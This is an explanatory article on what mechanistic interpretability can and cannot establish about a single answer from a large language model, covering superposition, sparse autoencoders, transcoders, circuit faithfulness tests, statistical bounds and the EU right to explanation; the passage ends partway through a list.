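# Explaining a single answer from a frontier AI model: what mechanistic interpretability can and cannot guarantee in 2026

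## How does a language model produce an answer, and what is there to explain?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior in terms of the computation inside it. These networks are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers design a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts text well. No programmer writes the rules the model uses to answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can train a model without understanding the resulting mechanisms, and that they almost never understand them.

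As of 2026, researchers can label many parts of a large model and identify some of the concepts active while it answers. But nobody can yet explain why a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) gave a particular answer and prove that the explanation is correct. Following one short prompt through a model helps show why this is difficult.

### From a prompt to the next token

A language model repeats one operation. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized production model at the time, the unfinished sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers, in California, so the correct continuation is "Sacramento", which Sonnet gives.

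The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. In DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a large Chinese model from 2026, each vector has 7,168 entries, according to the reference page *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. Each layer of the model adds to the vector at every token position without changing its number of entries. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

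Nearly all current language models are transformers, which means that their layers consist of two kinds of block, attention and multi-layer perceptron (MLP). For layer $l$ and token position $t$, the two updates are

$$\tilde{x}_t^{(l)} = x_t^{(l-1)} + \sum_h \mathrm{Attn}^{(l,h)}\big(x_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, x_t^{(l-1)}\big)$$

$$x_t^{(l)} = \tilde{x}_t^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_t^{(l)}\big)$$

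Here $x_t^{(l-1)}$ is the residual stream at position $t$ as layer $l$ receives it, $\tilde{x}_t^{(l)}$ is the same vector halfway through the layer, and $x_t^{(l)}$ is the vector passed to the next layer. $h$ runs over the layer's attention heads, small units that work in parallel. $\mathrm{Attn}^{(l,h)}$ is the vector that head $h$ adds. Its inputs are the vectors at positions 1 to $t$, so a head can use earlier tokens but not later ones. $\mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}$ is the vector that the MLP adds, and it depends only on the vector at the same position.

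An attention head computes a weight for each position up to the current one, based on how well the vector there matches the current position's vector under a learned comparison. It multiplies the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix and adds up the weighted results. Heads therefore move information from one token to another, while MLPs transform the information at each token. In the Bryant prompt, the model makes its prediction at the last word, "is", where the vector initially contains nothing about basketball. Any information about Bryant must reach that vector through attention, because no other component connects positions.

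After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores $s_i$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$. The software then takes the most probable token or, more often in chat use, draws one at random according to the probabilities. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

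Real systems are more complicated than these equations, which leave out normalisation steps that rescale the vectors. Many production models also replace the single MLP with a "mixture of experts", in which a gating function sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes. DeepSeek's model card shows that V4 also changes the plain addition of the residual stream. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the same two equations and concede that they simplify frontier architectures, but argue that most families of openly documented models fit them.

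### An exact account that nobody can use

Anyone with the weights can log every number in such a run. The log is a complete and exact account of why "Sacramento" came out, because it contains each value and the values the model used to compute it. In this sense, a language model's answer is far less mysterious than a person's. If the weights are secret, only the developer can produce the log.

The log is also too long for a person to read. According to DeepSeek's model card, V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. Each active parameter is used in roughly one multiplication per token, so a person checking one multiplication per second would need about 1,550 years to check the computation for a single token.

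Because every block only adds to the residual stream, the final score for "Sacramento" can be split (with the normalisation held fixed) into a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the original token vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this sum in full. The sum identifies the components that directly raised the score, but doesn't explain why they did so, since each was responding to what earlier components had added. One can instead trace whole routes from input to output, but there are too many to trace individually in a large model. The *Primer* describes a toy model with two layers, one head in each and no MLPs, which has four routes: one that bypasses both heads, one through each head alone, and one through both. Each further layer doubles the count. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model,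 has 96 layers, so even with one head per layer and no MLPs it would have $2^{96}$ routes, about $8 \times 10^{28}$.

Elhage and colleagues compare the task to reverse engineering a compiled program. The binary file fully describes what the program does, but a programmer who wants to understand it still tries to recover readable source code. Explaining a language model likewise requires an account that is both short and true. A short account is easy to write. For example, "Bryant played in Los Angeles, Los Angeles is in California, and the capital of California is Sacramento" is how a person might reason. But the model might have reached "Sacramento" through a stored association between Lakers players and Californian cities, or through several routes at once, and this explanation would sound just as plausible.

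### Neurons, features and superposition

An explanation shorter than the log has to use units larger than single multiplications, and neurons are the obvious candidate. An MLP consists of many neurons. Each one compares the incoming vector with its own pattern, produces a number called its activation, and adds a fixed output vector scaled by that number. If every neuron responded to one recognisable thing, a researcher could name them all and describe a run as a list of active neurons.

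Many neurons do not behave this way. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* gives the example of a neuron that responds to images of both cats and cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The individual entries of the residual stream are even harder to interpret, because its coordinate axes are arbitrary. One could rotate the whole vector space, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get a model that behaves identically.

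Interpretability researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. A direction can mix many neurons, and the amount of a feature present is how far the activation vector extends along its direction. The term "feature" has no settled definition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three candidates without committing firmly to any.

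The same work gives the standard explanation for polysemantic neurons, the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was rarely active, it began to store more of them, in overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, meaning that one active feature makes its neighbours look faintly active too. If features are active rarely enough, two seldom occur together, and the network can filter out the faint signals. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

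### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If concepts do lie in overlapping directions, someone has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train for this purpose on the activations of the first. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list:

$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

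Here $F$ is the number of features in the list, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active. The vector $e_i$ and the number $c_i$ determine which inputs activate feature $i$, ReLU turns negative values into zero, and $b$ is a constant vector. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total activity of the features. The penalty on activity forces most of the $f_i$ to zero on any given input.

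Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Researchers label a feature after training, based on the texts on which it is most active. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

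A sparse autoencoder describes what is present at one point in the model and leaves out how a layer got from its input to its output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed the transcoder for that. It has the same form but a different target. It receives the input of an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} z_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad z_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

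The symbols mean the same as before, with $z_i(x)$ as the activation of feature $i$, and training again balances accuracy against the number of active features. A researcher can then replace the MLP with the transcoder and follow the computation through features a person can name. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder, without knowing which model each came from, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. Whether such learned lists of features are needed at all is in dispute, since Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder features are effectively single neurons.

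### Interventions and circuits

A feature's label describes what the feature correlates with. To learn what the feature does, researchers intervene by changing an internal value while the model runs and watching the output. Ablation sets the value to zero or otherwise removes it. Patching replaces it with the value from a run on a different prompt, and steering holds it at a chosen level. Templeton and colleagues steered a feature that is active on insecure code, fixing it at five times its highest observed value. Sonnet then wrote a short C program with a buffer overflow, a security flaw, whereas the unmodified model had written the program correctly.

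Researchers use these parts and interventions to look for circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that produce a given behaviour. Elhage and Nanda's team described a well-known example in 2021, in small attention-only models. Suppose a text has contained "Kobe Bryant" and now reads "Kobe" again. A head in the first layer has already recorded, at the position of "Bryant", that the previous word was "Kobe". A head in the second layer, working at the new "Kobe", uses that record to find the position and copies "Bryant" forward, making it the likely next word. These two heads and the connection between them explain the behaviour for any pair of words. Circuits that run through transcoder features are the basis of attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how the features active on one prompt influence one another and the output.

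### Local explanation and global understanding

Finding the copying circuit answers a general question about what a model can do, but a user who wants to know why a model said "Sacramento" is asking about one run. Sharkey and colleagues trace the two questions to separate lines of research. Methods that score how much each part of an input mattered were developed to explain why a model made a particular decision. Mechanistic interpretability took its name and methods from the question of how a model solves a whole class of problems. A local explanation is an account of why a model gave one output to one input, while global understanding is knowledge of what the model's parts do across many inputs.

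Labelling every feature and seeing which are active is not enough to explain an answer, as the Bryant prompt shows. Templeton and colleagues ablated each active feature in turn and measured how much its removal lowered the score of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany", the most likely wrong capital. The five features with the largest effect were all relevant to the question: Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. But the Lakers feature ranked only 70th on the prompt by strength of activation, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect.

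The same feature can also strongly affect one answer and hardly affect another. On a prompt about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, with "Boston" as the expected continuation, removing the Bryant and Lakers features again had large effects. Removing the California or Los Angeles features changed little, although the label "California" is equally correct for both prompts. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. When they replaced "rival" with other words, the ablations found vaguer features related to trivia questions or places, and on some other prompts they found mostly features of the input words or of the output. The experiment also covers only one layer, in the middle of the model, so it misses steps the model completes earlier or later.

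For transcoders, Dunefsky and colleagues put the distinction into a formula. The direct contribution of an earlier feature $i$ to a later feature $k$ at the same position is

$$z_i(x) \times (d_i \cdot e_k)$$

The first factor is the activation of feature $i$ on this prompt, which is usually zero. The bracket measures how well the direction that feature $i$ writes lines up with the pattern that triggers feature $k$. It depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt, and a researcher can study it without running the model. By a similar calculation from the weights, Dunefsky and colleagues found a feature in the small model GPT-2 whose strongest triggers were fragments such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", and concluded that it generally responds to Polish surnames. This calculation doesn't show whether the feature played a part in any particular answer.

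Evidence from one prompt is an equally weak guide to how the model works in general. If an ablation on one prompt shows that a Polish-surname feature activated some later feature, an English-surname feature might also activate it, and the Polish-surname feature might not do so on another prompt. Attention makes it harder to separate the general mechanism from what happens on one prompt, because the attention weights a head assigns to earlier tokens change with every prompt.

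### From one token to a long answer

All of this concerns a single token. An answer of any length is a chain of them, and its probability is a product:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} p(a_k \mid q, a_{<k})$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $a$ is the answer of $n$ tokens, and $a_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before token $a_k$. Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the answer so far. A 2,000-token answer takes 2,000 predictions, and each standard attention head computes weights for about two million pairs of positions within the answer alone. V4 accepts texts of up to a million tokens.

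Long answers raise two problems more serious than their size. The first is randomness. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 60% and "No" 40%, the random draw lands on "No", and the next five hundred tokens argue for "No". Any later sentence can be correctly explained by the "No" already in the text, but an explanation of the "No" itself must include the random draw, and nothing inside the model explains why it landed there. The second problem is specifying what to explain. Templeton and colleagues could compare the model's scores for "Sacramento" and "Albany". If someone asks why a model advised against an operation, many different wordings could have expressed that conclusion, and no single score in the model represents it.

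Interventions also become somewhat harder to interpret. If a researcher removes a feature at the start and one early token changes, everything after it may change too, and the two answers soon have no matching positions to compare. Keeping the original text fixed makes comparison possible again, but it also removes any influence the feature had through the words it helped to choose. When the model is an agent, which issues commands and reads the results, part of the reason for its final answer lies outside the model, in the state of the computers it interacts with at the time. A different token can mean a different command, and then a different file, error message or web page for the model to read.

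## What would count as a faithful explanation, and what as a guarantee?

The chain from Bryant to Los Angeles to California to Sacramento sounds convincing whether or not Claude 3 Sonnet reached its answer that way. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's prediction.

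### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction. A developer can easily build a system that produces such explanations by training a second model on explanations that people have written. The second model will learn to write what a person would say, which need not reflect the first model's computation.

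People can't establish that an explanation is faithful just by reading it carefully, because anyone able to judge whether it matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights the words that supposedly mattered to a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this tool because they could tell which answers were correct, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works.

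The remaining option is to test the explanation against the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will pass perfectly, because an explanation simplifies and so must differ from the model somewhere. They call for measuring faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes or no. They also suggest that even when a method is unreliable in general, researchers might establish its faithfulness for a single input, which is what someone asking about one answer needs.

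### Three tests for a circuit

The tests that researchers most often apply to circuits come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, performs one task. The task is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is the indirect object, "Mary". The model gave the correct name a higher score than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences generated from templates.

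A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together do roughly this. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where. At the last word, other heads use this record to steer the attention of a later group, the name movers, away from "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction.

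To measure performance, Wang and colleagues subtracted the other name's score from the correct name's score and averaged the difference over many sentences. This average, $F$, was 3.56 for the full model $M$. To run the circuit $C$ alone, they replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar of the sentence but removes the information about which name is repeated.

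Their first test, faithfulness, requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small. The result was 0.46, which means the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. This test is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's idea of faithfulness because it compares only average outputs. A circuit whose gap was far too large on half the sentences and far too small on the other half could score perfectly, so the 87% is weak evidence about any one sentence.

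An account can also be faithful in this sense and leave out half the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. One circuit alone reproduces the model's output, but anyone who knows only about that one will wrongly expect the behaviour to disappear when it is disabled. The completeness test addresses this by removing the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit and from the full model:

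$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \ \text{ should be small for every } K \subseteq C$$

GPT-2 small has spare parts of this kind. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, the score gap fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so they tried random subsets, whole groups of heads with the same function, and subsets found by searching for a large mismatch. The circuit did well on the random subsets and the groups. But the search found subsets with a mismatch of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole score gap, so the explanation was still incomplete.

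Minimality requires that the circuit contain nothing irrelevant. For each head $v$, there must be some set $K$ of other heads such that, once $K$ is removed, also removing $v$ clearly changes the circuit's performance. All 26 heads passed, though for some the change was only about 1% of the model's score gap.

The three tests can disagree. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit without the backup heads, and its performance was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit. But it was much less complete when tested by removing random subsets of heads. None of the tests covers the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left running throughout. The model could not do the task at all when all the MLPs after the first layer were disabled.

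### Matching the steps as well as the output

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call agreement between outputs behavioural faithfulness. They want a stronger property, explanatory faithfulness, which requires each intermediate step of the explanation to closely match what the model computes at the corresponding stage. Causal abstraction, a theory that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) set out in *Causal Abstraction*, provides a way to test this. The test could run as follows for the Mary and John sentence.

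1. Write the explanation as an algorithm with explicit intermediate variables. Let $P$ be the place of the repeated name, first or second, in the opening clause. The algorithm works out $P$ and outputs the name in the other place. "John" comes second, so $P$ is "second" and the output is "Mary".
2. Map each variable to some of the model's activations. In GPT-2 small, $P$ could correspond to the outputs of the four heads that detect the repetition at the second "John".
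3. Choose another sentence in which the variable has a different value, such as "When Sarah and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". Here $P$ is "first".
4. Run the algorithm on the Mary and John sentence, but with $P$ taken from the Sarah and Tom sentence. It now outputs the name in second place, "John".
5. Run GPT-2 small on the Mary and John sentence, but with the outputs of the four heads taken from its run on the Sarah and Tom sentence. If the explanation is right, the model should now prefer "John" too.

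A swap of this kind is an interchange intervention. It tests more than ablation does, because the explanation has to predict what the model will do instead, not only that its performance will drop. In a similar experiment, Wang and colleagues patched in the outputs of those four heads from sentences with the repeated name in a different place. The score gap fell almost as much as when they patched the later heads that read the record. When the sentences had a different name in the same place, the effect was less than 8% as large. The four heads therefore carry the place of the repeated name and very little about which name it is. But the heads that read the record also pass on a weaker signal about the name itself, which an algorithm with $P$ as its only intermediate variable omits.

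In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, an algorithm is an abstraction of a model if every swap gives the same output in both. Since real explanations rarely achieve this, researchers report the share of swaps that match, the interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, M_{Z \leftarrow Z(s_k)}(b_k) = A_{P \leftarrow P(s_k)}(b_k) \,\big]$$

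Here $b_k$ is the sentence being completed in test $k$, and $s_k$ is the sentence that supplies the swapped value. $M$ is the model, $A$ is the algorithm, and $Z$ is the set of activations mapped to $P$. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this share as a graded measure of faithfulness, much like the one Jacovi and Goldberg had asked for.

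A variable can be spread across parts of many heads or neurons. For such cases, Geiger and colleagues also define swaps that convert the activations to new coordinates, exchange values there, and convert back. This suits models that store concepts as overlapping directions, though critics object that a flexible enough mapping can make almost any algorithm fit.

The result also depends on which swaps the researcher tries. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) simplified a small network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The original and simplified networks agreed in 99% of tests when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in 69% when the chance was 50%. A faithfulness score therefore means little without a description of the swaps used to measure it.

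### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable explanations of neural networks. Each criterion excludes something that people might otherwise accept as an explanation.

A model-level explanation covers only the network. It leaves out the rest of the system, which includes the software that draws tokens at random, any tools, and the reasoning that the model writes out. For example, GPT-2 small gave the correct name an average probability of 49%. A model-level explanation can account for that probability but not for the random draw that follows.

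"Ontic" means that the explanation refers to things that exist in the model. Someone might predict GPT-2's answers well by imagining that it keeps track of who is holding the drink, but the definition excludes this explanation unless something inside the model does track that.

Causal-mechanistic explanations follow the process from input to output without gaps. This rules out correlations (GPT-2 tends to output the name that appears once), purposes (it outputs "Mary" because its developers trained it to predict text) and general laws (language models favour grammatical continuations). All three statements may be true, but none describes the steps in between. Finally, a falsifiable explanation is one that an experiment could contradict, which rules out an account loose enough to fit any result of a swap.

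The definition doesn't specify how exact an explanation must be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. A rough account may be enough for steering a model, but certifying a safety-critical system requires a much finer one.

### The form of a guarantee

A guarantee makes those choices explicit. Let $M(x)$ be the model's output on input $x$, $E(x)$ the output that the explanation predicts, and $d$ a measure of the difference between them. The general form is

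$$\text{for every } x \in D: \quad d\big(E(x),\, M(x)\big) \le \delta$$

$D$ is the set of inputs that the guarantee covers, and $\delta$ is the largest error it allows. For the Mary and John task, $d$ could be the error in the predicted score gap between the two names. If $\delta$ were 0.46, on any sentence in $D$ where the explanation predicted a gap above 0.46 in favour of "Mary", the model would have to score "Mary" higher. Wang and colleagues' figure of 0.46 doesn't guarantee this, because it is a difference between two averages, and errors on individual sentences can be much larger.

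*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines a guarantee of this form for circuits. Its $D$ consists of a set of chosen inputs and every input within a fixed distance of them, such as all slightly altered versions of an image. The altered versions are included because a circuit can match the model on every tested input and stop matching after a tiny change to one.

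A small $\delta$ over a large $D$ isn't enough for a good explanation. A complete copy of the model satisfies the formula with $\delta = 0$ for every possible input, so a guarantee also needs a minimality requirement (Hadad and colleagues distinguish four formal versions). The formula also compares only outputs, so an explanation with the wrong steps can satisfy it. To cover the steps, the guarantee must hold for every input and under every swap in a stated set of interventions.

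### Four strengths of evidence

The weakest evidence for such a statement is a check on the one run in question. A researcher swaps the four heads' outputs in the Mary and John sentence and sees whether the model changes its preference to "John". The network is deterministic, so repeating the swap on the same sentence will always give the same result, but the check covers only that swap on that sentence. If the researcher compares only the outputs without a swap, even the rule "answer 'Mary' to exactly this sentence" passes.

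An average over many samples is stronger evidence because it shows whether the explanation usually works. Wang and colleagues' 87% is evidence of this kind. But an average can hide rare failures, and a sample average may differ from the true average by chance.

A statistical bound puts a limit on that chance error. Suppose each test gives a score between 0 and 1, $\hat\theta$ is the average over $n$ random tests, and $\theta$ is the true average over all the inputs and interventions that the researcher might have drawn. Then, with probability at least $1 - \alpha$,

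$$|\hat\theta - \theta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

For 2,000 tests and 95% confidence ($\alpha = 0.05$), the margin is about 0.03. The formula holds only if the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. Asiaee points out that in practice, researchers watch the results come in and may stop when the results look good, so a lucky streak can pass as a finding. Asiaee therefore uses intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results. The simplest version widens the margin at 2,000 tests to about 0.07. A more refined version takes into account that the scores vary little, which narrows the margin to about 0.005.

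Asiaee applied these intervals to circuits for the Mary and John task. In each test, Asiaee ran GPT-2 small on a sentence with altered names, restored the circuit's activations from the original run, and measured how much of the original score gap returned. For a circuit of 13 heads, 357 tests were enough to show that the average recovery was at least 95%. But a circuit of three heads reached the same threshold after 840 tests, so a tight bound on average recovery can't show which circuit is the better explanation. Asiaee acknowledges that the method certifies the value of a chosen measure but does not certify that the measure captures the mechanism.

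Only a proof over all of $D$ justifies the words "for every" in the guarantee. Such a proof covers inputs nobody has tested, including any an adversary might pick to make the explanation fail. Hadad and colleagues have proved such guarantees for circuits in image-recognition networks.

### What 300 successful tests establish

Suppose a researcher has explained one answer and wants to know whether the explanation also holds when the user words the question differently. The researcher draws 300 rewordings at random from some source, and on all of them the explanation's prediction is within $\delta$ of the model's output. If the explanation actually failed on a share $p$ of all rewordings from that source, the probability of seeing no failures in 300 independent draws would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives

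$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. With no failures in $n$ rewordings, the bound is roughly $3/n$, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million rewordings. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The researcher must also choose the explanation before looking at the 300 results. Someone who tests 20 explanations on the same rewordings and keeps one that passes has had 20 chances of a lucky pass. Asiaee's simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of candidates, which here doubles the bound to about 2%.

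Above all, the bound applies only to rewordings drawn in the same way as those tested. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 0.7% of sentences built from their original templates. When they mentioned the correct name once more, by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the rate rose to 23%. These are the model's mistakes, but an explanation's failure rate can jump in the same way when the source of the rewordings changes. A failure rate below 1% also does not mean that the explanation has a 99% chance of being right. If the tests compared only outputs, the explanation could pass all 300 and still describe the wrong steps.

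### The legal standard

European law sets a different standard for explaining a decision. Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people significantly affected by a decision that relied on the output of a high-risk AI system can in many cases demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date given in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept that date but postponed the rules for classifying the relevant systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, so it is unclear how far people can rely on the right before then. Data protection law already provides a similar right. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment.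 SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that in February 2025 the EU Court of Justice required a description of "the procedure and principles actually applied" that would let the customer understand which personal data had been used and how. Handing over the algorithm or listing every computational step would not be enough. The words "actually applied" come close to requiring faithfulness, but the court judged explanations by what the customer can understand, and it specified neither a tolerance nor a set of inputs for testing them.

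## If researchers can label most of a model's parts, why can they not explain an answer?

The boldest recent claim about a model's parts is that people can understand most neurons in current models directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder to untangle them. Nick Cammarata argued this in October 2026 in an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He is a researcher at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and has a commercial interest in the essay's conclusion. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work.

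Cammarata may well be right about most neurons, but each label describes a single part, and an answer depends on how a very large number of parts act together.

### Neurons with one main job

In many current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

$$a_i(z) = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot z) \times (u_i \cdot z)$$

Here $z$ is the vector that the MLP receives, and $g_i$ and $u_i$ are neuron $i$'s two learned patterns. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into almost zero, so the first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor sets the activation's sign. A positive activation adds the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, and a negative one subtracts it.

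A neuron has two "poles", one for each sign of its activation, and they can respond to different things. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Its most negative activations occur on texts about Pacific Northwest places such as Portland and Puget Sound, and its most positive ones occur on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern sierra".

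In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Results looked far worse in 2023, when OpenAI's *language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to explain every neuron in GPT-2 and called the explanations imperfect. Cammarata, who started that project, recalls that it found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

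The 90% figure depends on how weak an activation one counts. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. The figure also depends on what one counts as a single job, such as whether similar idioms in two languages are one job or two. When Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely and looked only at strong activations, the share of neurons that were not arbitrary mixtures was closer to 97%. Cammarata included a number mainly because early readers wanted one, and advises against relying on its exact value.

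### The dispute over superposition

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because of the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network stores concepts in overlapping directions, causing a single neuron to respond to unrelated things. If so, the mix of things a neuron responds to is close to arbitrary, and researchers learn little by studying the neuron alone. Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence for this view.

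Almost no neurons seemed interpretable in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. The superposition hypothesis suggests that they should instead have packed more unrelated concepts into each neuron.

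In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found the circuit that first illustrated superposition in an image model, where a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons. They took this to be a way of storing the feature, but such storage is useful only if later neurons read the combination back as a car. Cammarata now says that none do, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

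Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as the explanation for most neurons that still seem to mix topics. In this process, a neuron acquires related triggers one after another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last triggers would think they were unrelated.

Independent work by Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, partly supports this. They looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron may respond to several things across many texts but contribute only one of them at a time.

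But even if each neuron stood for exactly one concept, that would not rule out superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as representing more features than the activations have dimensions, which is different from one neuron responding to several concepts. All of a model's neurons write to the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, so their output vectors would still have to overlap there. Cammarata's evidence therefore mainly affects which units an explanation should use. If neurons are good enough, researchers can avoid the errors that a sparse autoencoder introduces, but they still have to work out how the neurons combined to produce an answer.

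### Testing the labels

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), replaces the essay's informal audits with measurements. AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and wrote a short description of each neuron. The team then tested how much another model could do with only the description.

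- In the detection test, a judge model had to say whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- In the simulation test, the team removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and substituted activations that a model had guessed from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
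- For input synthesis, a model used the description to write new text. The text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

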